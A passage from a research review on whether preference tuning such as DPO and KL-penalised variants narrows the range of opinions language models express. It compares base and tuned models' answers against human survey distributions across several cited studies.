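In a separate experiment, the method solved 58% of hard grade-school math problems with 128 attempts at each, compared with 49% for DPO and 54% for DPO at a slightly higher temperature. DPO did better on most of the easier problems. Raising the ratio also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions.

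The test most relevant to viewpoints used the 60 statements of the Political Compass, an online political quiz. Each model wrote 32 replies to every statement, and GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). On the median statement, the ratings varied about as much for Soft Preference Learning at a ratio of 2 as for DPO at a temperature of 1.4, and more for both than for ordinary DPO. But DPO at that temperature was less coherent and often wrote gibberish.

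Gibberish can inflate this measure of spread. In one published example, a largely garbled reply received a 4 although its readable part called the statement only "partially valid". The test also didn't compare the model's answers with human ones, so it can show that opinions varied more but not that they became more representative.

Slocum and colleagues also came closest to directly testing the effect of the divergence. They trained f-DPO models with seven α-divergences, ranging from reverse KL to forward KL, and kept β at 0.1. They used GPT-4o-mini to rate how much the perspectives differed in sets of four replies to the same prompt. They plotted these ratings against quality, which helps separate preserved diversity from weak learning. However, they don't give scores for the individual divergences.

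Even precise scores would not show whether tuned models preserve minority views. The prompts were ordinary requests from Anthropic HH, the rating covered approaches to a topic as well as viewpoints, and the judge often rated low-quality text as less diverse. No study in this section both varies only the direction of the KL penalty and compares the resulting opinions with those of a human population.

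### Surveys of base and tuned models

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and found that tuning on human feedback generally made them less representative of the US public. The clearest case was text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Its representativeness score was 0.66 for very conservative respondents and 0.71 for very liberal ones, while the base model davinci scored 0.77 for both. Even for the groups it matched best, text-davinci-003 was less representative than davinci because it gave each group's most common opinion and left out disagreement within the group.

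Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on seven datasets, most of which record how people's answers vary. On a set of international opinion questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers rose from 0.09 to 0.27 for both Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and from 0.11 to 0.16 for Llama 3.1. Tuning increased the divergence in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a synthetic task about random draws from an urn.

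Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, separated two abilities that earlier studies often combined. A model can answer as an individual many times, so that its answers form a distribution, or it can state what share of people would choose each option. They used 59 Pew questions about economics and asked models for the answers of the general public and of six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. For the first task, the models answered in their own words and another model assigned each answer to an option, which avoids any preference for particular option letters. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers, where lower is better. A uniform guess scores 0.271.

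| Model | Base, sampled answers | Tuned, sampled answers | Base, stated shares | Tuned, stated shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The tuned models' sampled answers were much further from people's, even at a raised temperature of 1.5. But two of the three tuned models were better than their base models at stating what share of people held each opinion. These two knew what people think but rarely expressed the less common opinions themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger tuned model, stated the shares most accurately, with a distance of 0.142.

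*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a more extreme version of this gap. A model was given a described persona and answered the same opinion question 50 times. In 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, all 50 answers were identical. That consistency might be reasonable for a single persona, but the model also gave the more common answer in all 200 attempts when the target was a 70/30 split.

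Claims about sameness in open-ended writing are less well supported. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper, argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier paper compared the similarity of these answers with that of replies to unrelated prompts. Any two replies to the same prompt would look alike by that standard, whoever wrote them. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and changing the prompt reliably increased diversity.

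As with calibration, comparisons of released models cannot show how much of the narrowing comes from the direction of KL.

### Is the base model's spread worth preserving?

A base model's varied answers may not represent anyone's opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. The models tended to favour options with particular labels, such as "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options to remove this effect, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. In the census data, the spread depends far more on the question. People divide almost evenly on sex, for example, but most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year.

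On average, the models' answers were no closer to the census than to a uniform guess. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that models seem to represent some groups best simply because those groups' own answers are nearly uniform. This may explain why, in Santurkar and colleagues' study, ada, the smaller of the two OpenAI base models, scored higher than davinci for every political and income group.

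The problem can also affect tuned models when they state a distribution. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), a tuned Olmo model's stated distributions matched Mongolia second best out of 66 countries and regions, because Mongolian answers were nearly uniform. The order of the options can also distort results. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing it moved a small tuned model's average answers by about 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale.

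Grief-Albert and colleagues provide some evidence that base models' answers contain more than noise. The differences between groups in the base models' answers followed the real differences fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, but were only about 70% as large. The tuned models' correlations were lower, at 0.35 to 0.59, and their differences between groups were about twice the real size, which suggests stereotyping. But the base models' sampled answers were better than a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation distance. By Wasserstein distance, they were better in 20 of 21, so the models often chose an option close to the right one.

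Even a base model that reproduced its training text perfectly would reflect how often people write down an opinion rather than how many people hold it. Santurkar and colleagues found that all the models they tested, including the base models, poorly represented people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. A forward or reverse KL penalty that keeps a tuned model close to such a base model would preserve these gaps. Santurkar and colleagues also caution against optimising models to match public opinion, since this could reproduce people's prejudices.

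Developers who want a model to represent a particular population can train it on that population's answers. *Spectrum Tuning* uses a form of SFT on data that include many people's answers to the same questions. On held-out datasets, the tuned models matched human answers better than their base models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. Where such data exist, the base model's spread of answers is a poor substitute for them. But Sorensen, Moore and colleagues point out that for many open-ended questions there may be no record of how often people give each answer. For those questions, a penalty for moving away from the base model could still preserve some disagreement in the model's replies, though not necessarily in the right proportions.
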